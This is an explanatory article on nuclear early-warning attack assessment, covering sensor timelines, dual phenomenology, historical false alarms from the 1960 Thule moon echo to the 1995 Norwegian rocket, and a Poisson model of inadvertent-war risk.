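# Automated nuclear early warning and false attack assessments between rivals

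## How does a sensor reading become an attack assessment?

Nuclear early warning means detecting and reporting missile launches before the warheads land. States do this with infrared satellites, long-range radars, computers and officers on permanent watch. They use this information to produce an attack assessment, a judgement of whether a detected event is an attack and, if so, its size, origin and targets. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command of the United States and Canada, does this work for both countries. Its commander must give the US president and the Canadian prime minister an official assessment if an attack on the continent from air or space seems to be under way.

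DeGering (2016), in *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*, traces the system back to the early Cold War, when the United States and Canada built lines of radars across the north to watch for Soviet bombers. Ballistic missiles flew over those lines, so from 1959 NORAD developed much larger radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which gave 15 to 25 minutes' notice of an attack over the North Pole. These could not observe a launch far beyond the horizon, so the United States also put successive generations of infrared sensors into orbit, from the 1960s to the present. Most of the public detail on how a signal becomes a judgement comes from the early 1980s, when several false alarms led Congress to investigate. More recent descriptions suggest that the steps still happen in the same order, although the hardware has changed.

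### From exhaust plume to radar track

An intercontinental missile fired from a Soviet silo in the 1980s would burn its motors for several hundred seconds, reaching about 7 kilometres a second at an altitude of roughly 200 kilometres. During that time its exhaust would be hot enough for a satellite to detect. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two senators who investigated the false alarms (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the system then compares the infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet launches.

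*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives the best public reconstruction of the timing. Within about 30 seconds of the launch, a "quick look" report flags something that could be a missile. Over the next minute and a half, a fuller report adds the probable launch point and heading. If several satellites have detected the event, computers try to merge their reports into a single message. Another half-minute of processing labels the event a threat or no threat.

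Once the motors burn out, the satellite loses most of what it was tracking. The warheads coast for about 1,000 seconds, climbing to about 1,000 kilometres before they fall. A radar can detect them only once they rise above its horizon, which Marsh estimates takes three to seven minutes after the computers label the launch. Unlike the satellite, the radar measures the position and speed of a solid object, from which a computer can work out where the object will come down.

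Meanwhile, staff in NORAD's underground complex at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, look for innocent explanations. One centre calls the sensor sites to ask whether their displays show the same thing. Another checks the object against a catalogue of known objects in orbit (more than 4,000 in 1985), a third reports solar activity, and a fourth provides intelligence. The commander then declares high or low confidence in the warning, a step for which Marsh allows 30 seconds.

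The routing of sensor data also affected which of NORAD's assessments other command posts could check. Four command posts received warning data: NORAD, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, its alternate in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles fed all four directly. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which passed on its results. An officer in Nebraska could therefore check NORAD's count of submarine-launched missiles against the raw sensor data, but had only NORAD's processed results from the radars facing the pole.

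### The conference calls

A possible launch brings the duty officers at the four posts together in a missile display conference. Officers held more than a thousand of these a year, many of them because someone had repositioned or reconfigured a sensor. Foreign test launches also triggered them. The conference ends when NORAD's commander judges whether the data show a threat to North America.

If a threat seems possible, the next level is a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members try to establish the nature of the threat. They also direct first steps to help American forces survive an attack, such as readying an airborne command post for take-off, and these steps can begin before anyone knows whether an attack is coming.

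The last level is the missile attack conference, which includes the president. Marsh writes in one passage that the commander needs high confidence to convene one, but in another that either confidence level is enough. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their risk model of inadvertent nuclear war, write that only a high-confidence assessment leads to one, at least in normal times. They knew of no American missile attack conference that had ever taken place.

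These names were used in the 1980s. DeGering describes a Pentagon-run "National Event Conference" that connects commands worldwide during an urgent event, so the three levels may no longer exist in their old form.

### The clock, and launch on warning

The table uses Marsh's estimates for two cases. The first four rows give the minutes left before impact. The last two give the time in which a president could still order a launch that would leave the ground before the enemy warheads arrived.

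| Step | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine-launched missile, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite report complete | 28 | 10 |
| Computers label the launch a threat | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Radar confirms | 20.5–24.5 | 2.5–6.5 |
| NORAD's commander states a confidence level | 20–24 | 2–6 |
| President's time, if carrying out a launch order takes 3 minutes | 17–21 | 0–3 |
| President's time, if it takes 6 minutes | 14–18 | 0 |

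It takes three minutes to encrypt, transmit, decrypt and authenticate the order and operate the missiles, if nothing goes wrong. Marsh thinks six minutes is more realistic because the crews would be in shock. The other assumptions are also generous: communications hold, the computers work, and the conferences last about a minute each while everyone waits for the radar. Slower conferences would leave the president less time to decide. A submarine that fires from 500 miles offshore instead of 1,000 leaves the president no time at all, and a missile on a flattened trajectory stays below the radar's horizon for longer, which delays confirmation.

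Other authors' figures differ in detail but follow the same pattern. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran 2019) gives flight times of eight to 35 minutes. Barrett and colleagues adopt earlier estimates in which an American president facing land-based missiles most likely has about 15 minutes if the decision waits for a second kind of sensor, and about 20 if it does not. A Russian leader has about 11 or 16 minutes. For a submarine-launched attack on Russia, their most likely value is zero whether or not the decision waits. All of these figures are reconstructions by outsiders or junior insiders, and nobody has timed a real case.

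Launch on warning sets a deadline for the attack assessment, because it means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads explode. Missiles in silos cannot move, and the other side knows where they are. If they would not survive an attack, their owner has to fire them before the warheads arrive or lose them. Bombers can take off on a false alarm and come back, but missiles cannot be recalled. A state that is prepared to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survives can keep checking a doubtful warning until the predicted time of impact has passed and nothing has happened. Under launch on warning, staff have to resolve the doubt while there is still time to launch the missiles.

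(Usage varies. Marsh reserves "launch on warning" for a launch on the evidence of one kind of sensor, and calls a launch that waits for two kinds "launch under attack", which she gives as American policy in 1985. In both cases the missiles leave before the first explosion, so launch on warning in the broad sense covers both.)

The deadline also limits what the decision-maker can contribute. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who says the decision-maker's role becomes "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". That seems too strong for the 20-minute case, in which a president could at least question the commander, but it is hard to disagree with for the three-minute case.

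### Why the system wants two kinds of physics

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two kinds of sensor, based on different physics, must both report an attack before anyone treats it as real. Hart and Goldwater call it a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system. *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says that no significant action follows a satellite report until another source verifies it, except when there is "early, substantial single-source evidence".

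Infrared satellites and radar can check each other because they have different sources of false alarms. Infrared sensors detect heat and light, so sunlight reflected at certain angles can resemble a missile's exhaust plume, but it returns no radar echo and does not follow a ballistic path. On radar, old rocket bodies falling out of orbit can look like incoming warheads because they are solid and fast, but no satellite will have detected a fresh launch to match them. A second infrared satellite would be a poorer check on the first, since whatever causes a false alarm in one may well cause it in the other.

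The rule protects against sensor errors, but less well against a fault in a computer or communications link that handles data from both sensors. It also delays the assessment. In Marsh's table, the wait for the radar accounts for nearly all the time between the first report and the commander's assessment. In the submarine case, a president who insists on a report from the second sensor may get it too late to use.

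A less obvious weakness is that the second source may not have to be a sensor. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified high confidence. Strategic intelligence here means the prior estimate of how likely the adversary is to attack. If Blair is right, a bad enough crisis provides one of the two indications before any sensor has reported, and a single false alarm is then enough for high confidence. Blair adds that NORAD was prepared, in a nuclear crisis, to treat an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack because saboteurs might have caused it. Russian requirements may also loosen in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues cite accounts in which the satellite signal matters less once forces are on high alert, and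 in which radar data alone can support a "missile attack" signal, although with stricter criteria.

This qualification is serious because a second sensor is useful as a check only if it doesn't share the first one's reasons for being wrong. An expectation of war cannot provide that check, since it doesn't detect missiles and is strongest when a mistaken launch is most likely.

### Five tasks for a machine

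Software could take over five different tasks along this chain, and arguments about "AI in nuclear command" often run them together.

Detection means picking a signal out of the background. Someone has to set the threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the system raises an alarm. Classification means deciding what the signal is, such as a missile of a known type, a satellite or a reflection. Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one estimate. Marsh notes that if a satellite and a radar place the same launch at slightly different points, the system may display two launches, and that debris can make four or five missiles look like 30.

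Estimating intention, unlike detecting missiles, means judging whether the other side is attacking or about to attack. That judgement draws on alert levels, troop movements, diplomacy and much else besides missile tracks. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a NORAD representative told Canadian legislators that the command detects ballistic missile launches around the world every day and tries to understand "the geopolitical situation that surrounds events". Officers sometimes describe detecting missiles and estimating intention as one job. Hensley, Caviness and colleagues (2015), writing in *Joint Force Quarterly*, want a fully integrated capability to identify, categorise and fuse strategic warning (signs that a war is coming) and tactical warning (signs that missiles are in the air).

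The fifth task is ordering a launch. In the system Marsh describes, a completely separate computer system controlled missile launches, and only people could order any action in response to a warning.

The subject here is the first four tasks. Computers were already doing much of the first three in 1985, when the coastal radars detected objects and began tracking them automatically. An automated assessor is software that turns sensor data or intelligence into an estimate of whether an attack is occurring or likely. It extends that earlier automation and may add the fourth task. Such software can be dangerous even without any control over weapons, because a leader with three minutes has little to go on except the estimate. But it may not make matters worse. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) list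 shorter decision time among the risks of AI and more decision time for leaders among its possible benefits.

### Ways of being wrong

A false alarm is a warning signal raised when no attack is occurring, whether or not anyone believes it. A missed attack is a real attack that the warning system does not report. If operators lower the detection threshold to catch every launch, more reflections will trigger false alarms, and if they raise it, the system might miss a real missile. Hart and Goldwater describe balancing these errors as a continuing problem. Marsh argues that nobody can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which is true for a given set of sensors, but better sensors, or an additional one of a different kind, can reduce both.

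A spurious attack assessment is a judgement that an attack is under way or imminent when it is not. Most false alarms never lead to one, because someone along the chain works out what has happened. Writers who count "false alarms" do not always distinguish the two. Marsh counts only displays that showed missiles heading for defended territory and that routine checks had not already resolved. Others writing at the time counted every conference on a possible threat, which gives a far larger number.

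Spurious assessments also differ in what they get wrong. Some are errors about an event, such as reporting a missile when none is flying, or getting the number of missiles or their destination wrong. The destination can be wrong even when every sensor is working. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) defines a "threat fan" as the range of places where a missile on a given heading and trajectory might land. In March 1980, the threat fan of one Soviet training launch appeared to include the United States. The missile was real, and a second sensor would have confirmed the launch.

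Other errors are about intention, where an adversary is judged to be preparing an attack when it is not. The underlying facts may all be correct, since bombers may have dispersed and submarines left port for an exercise or out of fear. Errors about events usually end quickly, because the radar finds nothing or the missile falls in the ocean, but errors about intention have no such natural end. Dual phenomenology does not help with them, because no sensor measures what a government means to do, and a clear radar screen is compatible with an attack planned for tomorrow.

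## What caused the known nuclear false alarms?

Most public knowledge of mistaken missile warnings comes from a handful of episodes. A radar in Greenland picked up the moon in 1960, NORAD's computers produced false attack warnings in 1979 and 1980, a Soviet satellite mistakenly detected American missiles in 1983, and a research rocket alarmed Russia in 1995. The American episodes are much better documented than the Soviet and Russian ones. Congress and its auditors investigated the 1979 and 1980 alarms within two years, and the government has since declassified some internal correspondence. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian alarms depend mainly on what participants said years later, so their details are less reliable.

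### The moon over Thule, 5 October 1960

The radar station at Thule, in north-western Greenland, was the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. Four days after it reached initial operating status, its signals set off a level-five alarm, then the highest level, at NORAD's operations centre in Colorado. In *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, Ray attributes the alarm to the rising moon.

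Thule's search radars sent out pulses in two flat fans, tilted 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizontal. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer could use those crossings to estimate its path and roughly where it would land. The moon crossed the fans in the same order. Its distance was more than 80 times the radar's planned range, but the pulses were strong enough that they could still return a detectable echo about two and a half seconds later. A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. If it sends more pulses before the echo arrives, it may match the echo to a later pulse and place the moon much closer than it is.

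NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no impact predictions followed, as they would have for a missile heading to North America. The upper fan's report also came twenty minutes after the lower fan's, much too long a gap for a missile.

Later versions of the story are more dramatic and contradict each other. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) says the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of missiles. Time, describing a television re-enactment, reports more than a hundred objects on the screens and staff considering advising Washington to retaliate. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, a press report from more than a year after the event, mentions a single missile and says Strategic Air Command responded quickly.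 Ray gives neither a missile count nor a probability, so the 99.9 per cent figure is best left out of arguments about the certainty that early computers reported. Both Time and Ray report that impact predictions were missing.

Engineers then stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. Radio test equipment and vehicles near the reflectors produced spurious signals in one fan at a time. The Air Force fitted suppressors to the vehicles and moved the test equipment into screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments looked more like missiles because they crossed both fans. They kept triggering alarms at Thule and at a second site, in Alaska, until engineers modified the system in July 1961.

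In its 1957 specification, the Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena but, according to Ray's summary, had not mentioned the moon. The original plan included tracking radars, which lock on to an object and follow it, partly to reduce false alarms. To stay under a budget ceiling, the Air Force opened Thule without any. A tracking radar would probably have shown quite soon that the object was moving far too slowly to be a missile, but workers did not finish Thule's first one until the following July.

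### A simulated attack at NORAD, 9 November 1979

Nineteen years later, NORAD's warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles approaching North America. That figure comes from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents. Hart and Goldwater, whose Senate report concentrates on the following June, write in a single line that someone had inadvertently introduced simulated data into the computer system. A declassified official report that the Archive published also gives the immediate cause as a test attack scenario that had entered the automated warning system.

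The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012) points to software that simulated attacks as the source of the 1979 NORAD false alarm. It treats as a distortion the popular story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats. The usual remedy for a technician's mistake is better training. But according to GAO, NORAD was testing software on the same computers that processed live warnings, and better training would not have changed that. The system was also large and new. It had come into use that year, and by 1981 it consisted of 84 computers with more than 10 million software instructions.

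The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear risk, missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The airborne command post, from which a president could direct forces in a war, took off without the president. Gulf News reports that ten interceptors also took off. NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible enough to justify a threat assessment conference.

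Staff could identify the error because the simulated data had entered at the computer, after the point where real sensor data arrives. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Staff called the radar sites, which had no sign of an attack, and after six minutes the satellites had not confirmed one either. The Union of Concerned Scientists also partly credits the low tension between the two countries at the time, which made people sceptical from the start.

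(The National Security Archive gives eight minutes and, in a headline, has NORAD concluding at that point that an "Attack Was Underway". That is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, or with Hart and Goldwater's statement that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. A missing "no" would explain it.)

Afterwards NORAD built a $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs that was functionally equivalent to the Cheyenne Mountain computers but physically and electrically separate from them. GAO expected this to prevent a recurrence, since nobody would need to test software on the live system. The diplomatic damage took longer to deal with. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes a Soviet complaint of "extreme danger". Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about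 handling them that disturbs me".

### The faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of any launch. Meanwhile, the duty controller ordered the alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. The display then showed land-based missiles as well, and later the Pentagon's command centre received signs of a submarine-launched attack.

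Hart and Goldwater trace these false alarms to one integrated circuit. NORAD continually sent a test message to the other command posts so they could check that the lines were working. The message used the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A device called a multiplexer assembled these messages after the main computers had finished their analysis. When one of its chips failed, the multiplexer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, in different parts of the message and for different recipients. NORAD staff could not see this happening because they had no display of the messages they were sending.

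The randomness of the numbers made the error easier to recognise. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers on the displays followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the indications differed significantly from post to post. Strategic Air Command's direct feeds from some of the sensors also helped expose the error. A fault that put the same plausible number in every message would have been harder to dismiss, although the direct feeds would still have contradicted it.

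The Pentagon duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the survival measures that go with such a conference were already under way, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

NORAD's engineers then ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the error. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June the error recurred, and Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon again received indications of an attack. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. The engineers ran this test on the live system seven months after the November alarm, and the separate test centre did not begin operating until the end of September.

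Sources disagree about whether the second alarm led to a threat assessment conference. GAO lists one for 6 June, but Hart and Goldwater do not. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written the same day, puts the response below that level and seems more reliable.

A well-known anecdote may also belong to June 1980. Unredacted (2012), the National Security Archive's blog, quotes former CIA director Robert Gates on a phone call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at home at three in the morning. His military assistant, William Odom, was calling to report 250 Soviet missiles, a number that then rose to 2,200. The blog dates the call to November 1979, but the hour fits 3 June 1980 much better, and Odom wrote after that alarm that he had monitored the conference call during the night. A chip that turned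 zeros into twos might also explain the count of 2,200, but not the count of 250, so the story may combine two events or contain a slip of memory.

Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, because people evaluated the data at each step and only people could order a response. GAO writes that the same series of failures "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgements can be true, since a government can frighten its rival without coming close to a launch. After three incidents in May and June, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and warned him to expect another false alert. Brown relied on what he called "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis.

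Hart and Goldwater also raise the opposite danger, that staff might not recognise a real attack if stray data came first. The staff had dealt well with the bad data, but there was "an air of confusion" after they had identified it. An operator who has just rejected one warning as a fault has a reason to reject the next, which could waste several minutes in a real attack.

Most of the repairs were simple. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and installed a display of outgoing messages. New software compared each message with the information used to create it. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the contents have changed on the way, the numbers will almost certainly differ. This only works if the sender calculates the number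 before the data pass through the faulty part, which is presumably why the engineers wanted the check to cover the whole chain. Strategic Air Command had instructed duty officers to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. It now required them, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first.

In 1985 GAO told Congress that false events were still occurring despite NORAD's corrections. It also found that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically, so two command posts could disagree even when no part was broken.

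### The Oko satellite alarm, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time, the Soviet early-warning satellite system, Oko, reported the launch of one American intercontinental missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer, was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the system's command centre near Moscow. He later recalled that the computer rated the reliability of the warning as "highest".

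Oko's satellites flew in Molniya orbits, which are long ellipses tilted steeply to the equator. Each orbit takes about 12 hours. The satellite passes quickly over the southern hemisphere at low altitude, then climbs to nearly 40,000 kilometres above the northern hemisphere, where it moves slowly enough to observe one region for hours.

From that height the satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so a missile that had climbed a little way would show up against the blackness of space. Detection is harder for a satellite looking straight down, because it must pick out the exhaust plume against sunlit ground and cloud.

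The drawback of the shallow angle is that light striking a surface at a grazing angle can carry on in roughly the same direction with great intensity, as sunlight does off a wet road when the sun is low. The alarm came just after midnight in Moscow, when it was afternoon over the missile fields of the American plains. The accepted explanation is that the sun, some high-altitude clouds and a satellite came into a rare alignment, so that the clouds reflected bright sunlight into the sensor from the area where the missiles were. The software classified the bright spots as exhaust plumes.

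This helps explain the reliability rating, which sounds odd in retrospect. The light was real, the sensor detected it properly, and the signal evidently met the program's tests for a launch. A rating calculated from the satellite data could show how well the signal passed those tests. It could not include radar data, which did not yet exist, or show how probable an American attack had been a minute earlier. Someone reading "highest" on a screen could easily conclude that an attack was almost certain.

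Petrov judged the warning false for reasons unrelated to the rating. He had learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. The system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had still found nothing several minutes later, but he could not have had that evidence at the start because the radars could not detect anything beyond the horizon.

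How far the warning travelled is uncertain. In some accounts Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and in others he kept it to himself. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile defence units, said he was the first to hear Petrov's report, which supports the accounts in which Petrov told his superiors. Petrov said that his superiors praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the duty log. He believed they could not reward him without punishing the people responsible for the system.

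The Soviet Union later corrected the fault by checking the reports against those from a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator. This check falls short of dual phenomenology, but it helps prevent this error because a reflection that dazzles one sensor will usually miss a sensor elsewhere.

### Would Petrov's report have led to a launch?

Petrov's job was to report an attack to his superiors. They would have had to accept the report and pass it on, and the political leadership would then have had to decide to fire. These steps are missing in the most familiar account, in which Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war because Soviet strategy required an immediate counter-attack once the early-warning system had reported missiles.

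They would also have expected radar confirmation, which would not have come because no missiles were in the air. On the estimates that Barrett and colleagues use, waiting for it would have taken about five minutes and still left time to act. A Soviet leader had a strong reason to wait, because the alternative was to begin a nuclear war over five missiles that could not have disarmed the Soviet Union.

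The case for greater danger is that the Soviet leaders who would have received the report were badly frightened in 1983. According to a speech by Yuri Andropov published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's main objective since 1981 had been not to miss American preparations for a nuclear strike. By September 1983 Andropov was the Soviet leader, and earlier that month Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew Andropov well, thought that a confirmed satellite warning might have persuaded the leadership to attack first. Bruce Blair believed that the whole Soviet system was set up to expect an attack and respond very quickly, and he considered the false alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

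Blair's point is serious because fear can make people demand less confirmation. Kalugin's scenario does not involve the radars, since a leader who decides to strike first no longer waits to see whether missiles arrive.

Even so, a launch seems unlikely to have followed from this warning alone. Several officials would have had to ignore an obvious oddity in the data, and a leader would then have had to act on a report that the radars were about to contradict. Petrov probably prevented a period of several minutes in which anxious leaders had an apparently reliable report of an attack and no evidence yet against it. His engineering knowledge mattered in those minutes. He knew that the satellites were new and imperfect, while a minister woken in the night might have known only that the computer had given the warning its highest rating.

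### The Norwegian research rocket, 25 January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, on Norway's north-western coast, to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, near Murmansk, detected it. The rocket's speed and path resembled those of a Trident, a missile carried by American submarines, and when its stages separated, the pieces looked like several warheads.

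In 1983, Petrov had treated the small number of missiles as evidence against an attack, and the same reasoning applied to a single rocket. But Russian officers had in mind a scenario in which one warhead would explode at high altitude and its electromagnetic pulse would blind Russia's radars before the main attack. In that case, they would expect to see a single missile first. The rocket eventually reached 1,453 kilometres, which was high enough to fit this scenario.

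The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. His "nuclear briefcase", the communications set through which a Russian president can authorise a launch, became active, and by some accounts submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation. Radar tracking then showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia. It landed near Spitsbergen, as planned, 24 minutes after launch.

The scientists had notified 30 countries of the launch, including Russia. The Russian Foreign Ministry received the notice but did not pass it to the General Staff. An anonymous Russian general later blamed the notice's wording, which asked for the information to go to seafarers, and said officials had taken this literally. Afterwards, the governments involved revised their procedures for announcing launches.

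NORAD made the same kind of error on a smaller scale in March 1980, when it misread a Soviet training launch. In both cases the launch was real, and the mistake was about where the rocket was going and why. According to a White House account published by the National Security Archive, the threat fan, the area where the missiles might land, covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, once tracking data showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

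### How serious was the 1995 alert?

The 1995 alert was the most serious of the known alarms, measured by the rank of the person it reached. None of the American alarms led to a missile attack conference, the level that brings in the president. The 1995 alert is also the only publicly known time a nuclear-armed state has activated its leader's briefcase in response to a possible attack.

Activating the briefcase only put Yeltsin in a position to decide, and there is little public evidence that he came near to ordering a launch. The Cold War had been over for several years, and the officers had one track to explain, with no other sign of an American attack. No public Russian investigation matches the Senate report on June 1980, so there is weaker evidence for the timing and the orders to submarines than for the details of the American false alarms.

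In the most alarming account, the Russians used up eight of the ten minutes available for a decision. Ten minutes is roughly the time a missile from the Barents Sea would need to reach the Russian mainland. If that is the whole flight time, however, it is misleading to say that Yeltsin had two minutes left. On Barrett and colleagues' estimate for submarine-launched attacks, he may never have had enough time to launch before impact. He could still have ordered a launch by mistake, and a leader who believes he has no time may do something worse than one who has ten minutes.

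The alert is best read as a serious failure to pass on information, and as proof that a warning about one harmless rocket could reach the president in peacetime. It is weak evidence that Russia nearly launched. The radar track settled what the rocket was doing without anyone having to act on a guess. The outcome might have been different in a year like 1983, or if the rocket had flown towards Russia for longer.

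### Which of these would better software have prevented?

The table groups the cases by cause and adds an alarm from October 1979, when a radar in Oregon reported an old rocket body as a missile launch. The rocket body is in the first group because, like the moon, it was a harmless object that a working sensor detected, though it fits slightly less neatly because it was man-made.

| Cause | Cases | Where the error entered |
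|---|---|---|
| Natural signal | Moon, 1960; sunlight on clouds, 1983; falling rocket body, October 1979 | Interpretation of a real signal |
| Test data | Simulated attack, November 1979 | NORAD's computers, after the sensors |
| Component fault | Faulty chip, June 1980 | Message assembly, after the analysis |
| Real launch misread | Soviet training launch, March 1980; research rocket, 1995 | Judgement of destination or purpose |

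Of the known false alarms, those of November 1979 and June 1980 are the ones better software would most clearly have prevented. GAO considered both kinds of failure preventable and blamed them on procedural errors and insufficient software checks. In June, a program that compared the outgoing message with the analysis behind it would have caught the stray digits. In November, a permanent label on simulated data might have been enough to prevent the alarm, although the separate test centre was safer because software can lose a label.

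Neither remedy involves detecting missiles more accurately. Better software for recognising attacks could even have made the November false alarm worse, because exercise designers try to make their data look like a real attack. A program that judged only that resemblance would have given a good simulation a high score.

Software can also easily filter out natural signals, since astronomers can predict the moon's position and engineers can calculate when a satellite will face reflected sunlight. In both 1960 and 1983, though, engineers made the correction only after the alarm. Thule had been operating for four days, and Oko was also new. A warning system in its first months has encountered only some of the harmless things that can resemble a missile, and its designers can write rules only for the ones they have thought of. Better software would probably have prevented these alarms if someone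 had foreseen the cause or tested the system for long enough, but both are hard to do.

The research rocket false alarm would have been the hardest for software to prevent. The radar correctly detected a large rocket, but the announcement that would have explained the launch was in a letter at the Foreign Ministry. A program that matched radar tracks against announced launches might have helped if someone had entered the announcement. In the March 1980 case, faster tracking could have narrowed the threat fan sooner, but the fan accurately reflected the uncertainty in the early data. GAO expected misleading launch indications to occur again because nobody can build a system to cover all exceptions.

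## How often do false alarms occur, and how likely is one to end in a launch?

The Center for Defense Information, an American research group, counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack on the United States from 1977 through 1984, or about seven a day. *Let's go No-LOW*, a 2004 article that repeats the figure, adds that more than 5 per cent of them were serious enough to need a second look. Based on NORAD's yearly numbers for 1977 to 1983, which Marsh obtained, the total appears to be mostly a count of meetings.

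| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

If there were another 2,988 routine conferences in 1984, an ordinary number for those years, the routine total would be 20,784. The 999 conferences on possible threats equal 5.6 per cent of the routine ones, which also fits. The Center may have counted something else, but if it counted routine conferences, most of its "false indications" never looked like an attack on the United States, since Hart and Goldwater describe those conferences as dealing with events other than threatening or ambiguous launches.

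The conferences on possible threats are the closest thing to a public count of false alarms. They averaged 143 a year over seven years, during which only six threat assessment conferences took place.

Even these columns partly reflect NORAD's rules for calling conferences. Conferences on possible threats rose sixfold, which Marsh attributes to the calibration of new, more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's criteria for calling a conference. Threat assessment conferences stopped after 1980, but NORAD's practice for calling them had also changed by 1985. If a sensor site did not confirm a report, the commander would probably end the process before calling one.

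The counts also do not properly cover faults in computers and communications, which caused the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. NORAD kept no records of these faults before June 1980. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such faults might send out false information two or three times a year.

NORAD has released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). They knew of no more recent American false alarms, but thought this might reflect secrecy rather than an absence of alarms. They had no yearly figures for the Soviet Union or Russia, only individual incidents such as those of 1983 and 1995. Comparable Chinese figures do not seem to be public either. Estimates of today's risk therefore have to start from an American series that ended more than 40 years ago.

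### From alarms to a yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues built the most complete published model based on that series. It covers inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one government wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires what it believes is a counter-attack. It excludes unauthorised launches and deliberate first strikes.

False alarms in the model arrive at random, independently of each other and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If the rate is x a year, the chance of at least one alarm in t years is

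1 − e^(−xt)

The same formula gives the chance of a war, once x stands for the rate of alarms that end in a launch. To find that rate, the authors use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Where any one of several events would be enough, their rates add. Where several conditions must hold together, their probabilities multiply. The total rate is therefore

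x = Σ (xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …)

where xᵢ is the yearly rate of one kind of false alarm, and each p is the chance that one more safeguard fails.

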